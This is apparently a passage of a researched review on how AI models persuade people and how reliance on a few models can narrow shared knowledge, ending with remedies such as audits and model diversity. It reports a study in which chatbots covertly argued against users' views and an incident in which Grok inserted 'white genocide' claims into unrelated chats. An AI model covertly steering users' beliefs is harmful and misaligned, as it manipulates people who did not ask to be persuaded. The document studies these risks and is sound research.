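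### How much of the effect lasts

Assistants can change people's minds in the moment. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted people's ratings more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. It lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

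People were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

Most of the effect of a single conversation wore off. The researchers contacted the participants in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable.

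Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot changes people's views when they haven't asked for a debate. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, some people's chatbots spent eight weeks arguing against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, although a broader three-question scale showed a small effect. In another group, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

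Part of the gap comes from timing, because people in the second group answered straight after their conversation. But the covert chatbot also had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers put an economic news story and suggested topics on the home page, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention a basic income. People who had more conversations in which it did so didn't change their views more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

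This is good evidence against the fear that a company could turn its users against a policy by slipping in remarks. It is less reassuring about contested facts. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism has raised the subject herself and wants an answer, so her case is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. A small effect also matters more if it pushes everyone in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had people discuss policy questions with several models and found no significant difference between the models in how they changed people's views.

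Even correct help from an assistant may not teach people to judge claims for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) ran three sessions over four weeks in which 67 people judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session, people judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI, judged them again, and then judged new items alone.

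Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points with the AI's help. But people's unaided accuracy at the start of a session was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items immediately after using the AI was 15.3 points lower, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The decline came almost entirely from failing to spot fakes.

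The study had no group that judged the news without ever using the AI, so tiredness or boredom might explain the drop. The safer conclusion is that people's own skill didn't improve, even though the researchers had removed the items the AI got wrong. People tended to be better at spotting fakes unaided if the AI had asked guiding questions in more of their conversations, and worse if it had given them the answer at once. An assistant could try asking more questions, though these correlations don't show that doing so would help.

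### From one person's belief to shared knowledge

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term *belief offloading* for relying on something outside yourself to form, keep or revise a belief. In their account, it requires that a person believes a claim because of what the AI told her, reasons or acts on it, and keeps the belief so that it guides later decisions. A user might believe that magnesium helps with sleep because an assistant said so, buy some, and still be recommending it to friends a year later.

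By this definition, people also offload beliefs onto doctors and encyclopedias. But Guingrich and colleagues worry that when a few companies update their models, many people's beliefs could shift in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that a single conversation often won't create a lasting belief, but someone who has bought the magnesium and told her friends about it has more reason to remember the conversation than a volunteer in an experiment does.

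*Knowledge collapse* is a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) looks for an early stage of it in models' answers about how to deal with climate change. The paper compares eight model families before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, and finds that this training narrowed the range of solutions the models mentioned. It also cites a study of 27 models whose answers contained a narrower set of claims than a basic web search returned.

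Some narrowing is good, since an assistant should leave out nonsense. It becomes harmful when people stop producing and checking knowledge elsewhere. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge, while an AI that supplies the diagnosis only helps the patient. If doctors then make less effort, shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI's later answers get worse because they depend on it. In the model, shared knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once the AI meets their immediate needs. It is an open question whether doctors and researchers will do that.

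Text that people write with AI also becomes material for other AI systems. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote at least part of about 9% of American news articles. *RAG Collapse* (2026) points out that a person can pass on a model's answer without copying its words, for instance by asking ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writing an article about them. Software that detects AI-written text would miss that article. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which AI writing help made people's texts more alike and could also change the views they expressed.

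Suppose ten websites publish articles based on one chatbot's wrong answer about magnesium. If another assistant then searches the web, it finds ten pages that agree, and since models tend to follow repeated claims, it may present the mistake as a consensus.

Simulations suggest that checking answers can prevent the worst effects of this influence. Research on social learning describes *Rogers' paradox*, in which easy copying need not make a population better off when the world keeps changing, because copying spreads until too few people are learning things first-hand. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations in which Collins and colleagues added an AI to such a population. The paradox remained unless people could notice that a copied answer had failed and then learn for themselves. That works well for a bad recipe, but a parent who accepts a false answer about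 vaccines and autism will probably never see it fail.

### Shared answers can also correct errors

The best reply to these concerns is that relying on the same source can leave fewer people wrong. Suppose 1,000 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right about a question. On average, 400 of them will be wrong. If they all follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, that average falls to 100.

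But when all 1,000 people follow the assistant, that average comes from nine questions that everybody gets right and one that everybody gets wrong, with nobody left to object. When they judged independently, a majority vote would almost always have been right, and the minority could have learned from the others.

A parent deciding about a vaccine is better off with a 90% chance of being right than a 60% chance. The loss of independence matters more among the people who find and correct mistakes. If researchers, journalists and health agencies keep doing their own work, someone can still discover the one answer in ten that the assistant gets wrong. That mistake can last much longer if they rely on the same few models.

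Many people also shared the same errors long before chatbots, such as the widespread claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. In several experiments, chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The 4,088 AI conversations in *DeliberationBench* moved people's views much as deliberative polls do, in which people discuss an issue after reading balanced information about it. However, deliberative polls bring partisans closer together, and the conversations showed no sign of doing so.

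Earlier media were concentrated too. For decades, most Americans who watched the national evening news chose between three television networks. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that mass media also influenced which subjects the public thought about. They think the internet spread that influence more widely and that a few models could concentrate it again. But rival journalists could watch a broadcast and correct it, and they can't do that with an assistant's private answers.

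### Remedies

Showing users that sources disagree would make them less likely to adopt one answer without question. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose chatbots that present several personas side by side, each with a different perspective. They call for studies of how real users respond, because most work of this kind has relied on automated scores or expert ratings. The design has a serious weakness for contested facts, because one model usually plays all the personas, so they can share its errors while looking like separate opinions. Three personas that agree about magnesium may be no better evidence than one, and two that disagree about vaccines may create a false balance. Quoting real organisations that did their own research would be better.

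A wider variety of models would help if they made different mistakes. In Peter and colleagues' study, a model built for climate questions kept a broader range of solutions than general ones. But having more companies is not enough, since the seven model families in Kohli's panel still shared mistakes. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the models' votes, which closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Developers could publish how strongly their model's errors correlate with those of its rivals, so that hospitals and newsrooms could choose a second model whose errors differ from the first's. Competition alone may not produce models that err differently, because companies compete on accuracy and the more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

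If users could choose their assistant's sources, one company's choice would no longer affect everyone. This would reduce shared errors that come from search results, but not those that a model learned in training. Some people would also choose worse sources than the company would have, so there would be more individual errors but fewer that everyone shares.

Outside audits could catch a company that steers its users. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. Velez and colleagues argue that subtler steering must also show up in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could find it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. An auditor who uses a new account might miss answers that depend on a user's history, so some tests should use accounts with long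 and varied histories.

Audits are harder when the problem is an honest mistake. An auditor can see that an answer about magnesium has changed without knowing which version is right, and comparing it with other models' answers won't help much if they share the error. The auditor needs help from people who have read the trials. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that because audiences can't screen out false claims, accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the systems. That is a reason to let independent specialists test the answers.

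None of these measures keeps other sources independent. Marchal and colleagues recommend technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to think without AI. Such records would let an assistant treat ten articles based on one chatbot answer as a single source, if the writers disclosed the chatbot's role. Somebody also has to keep paying for new trials and original reporting, because recording where claims came from doesn't produce new evidence.
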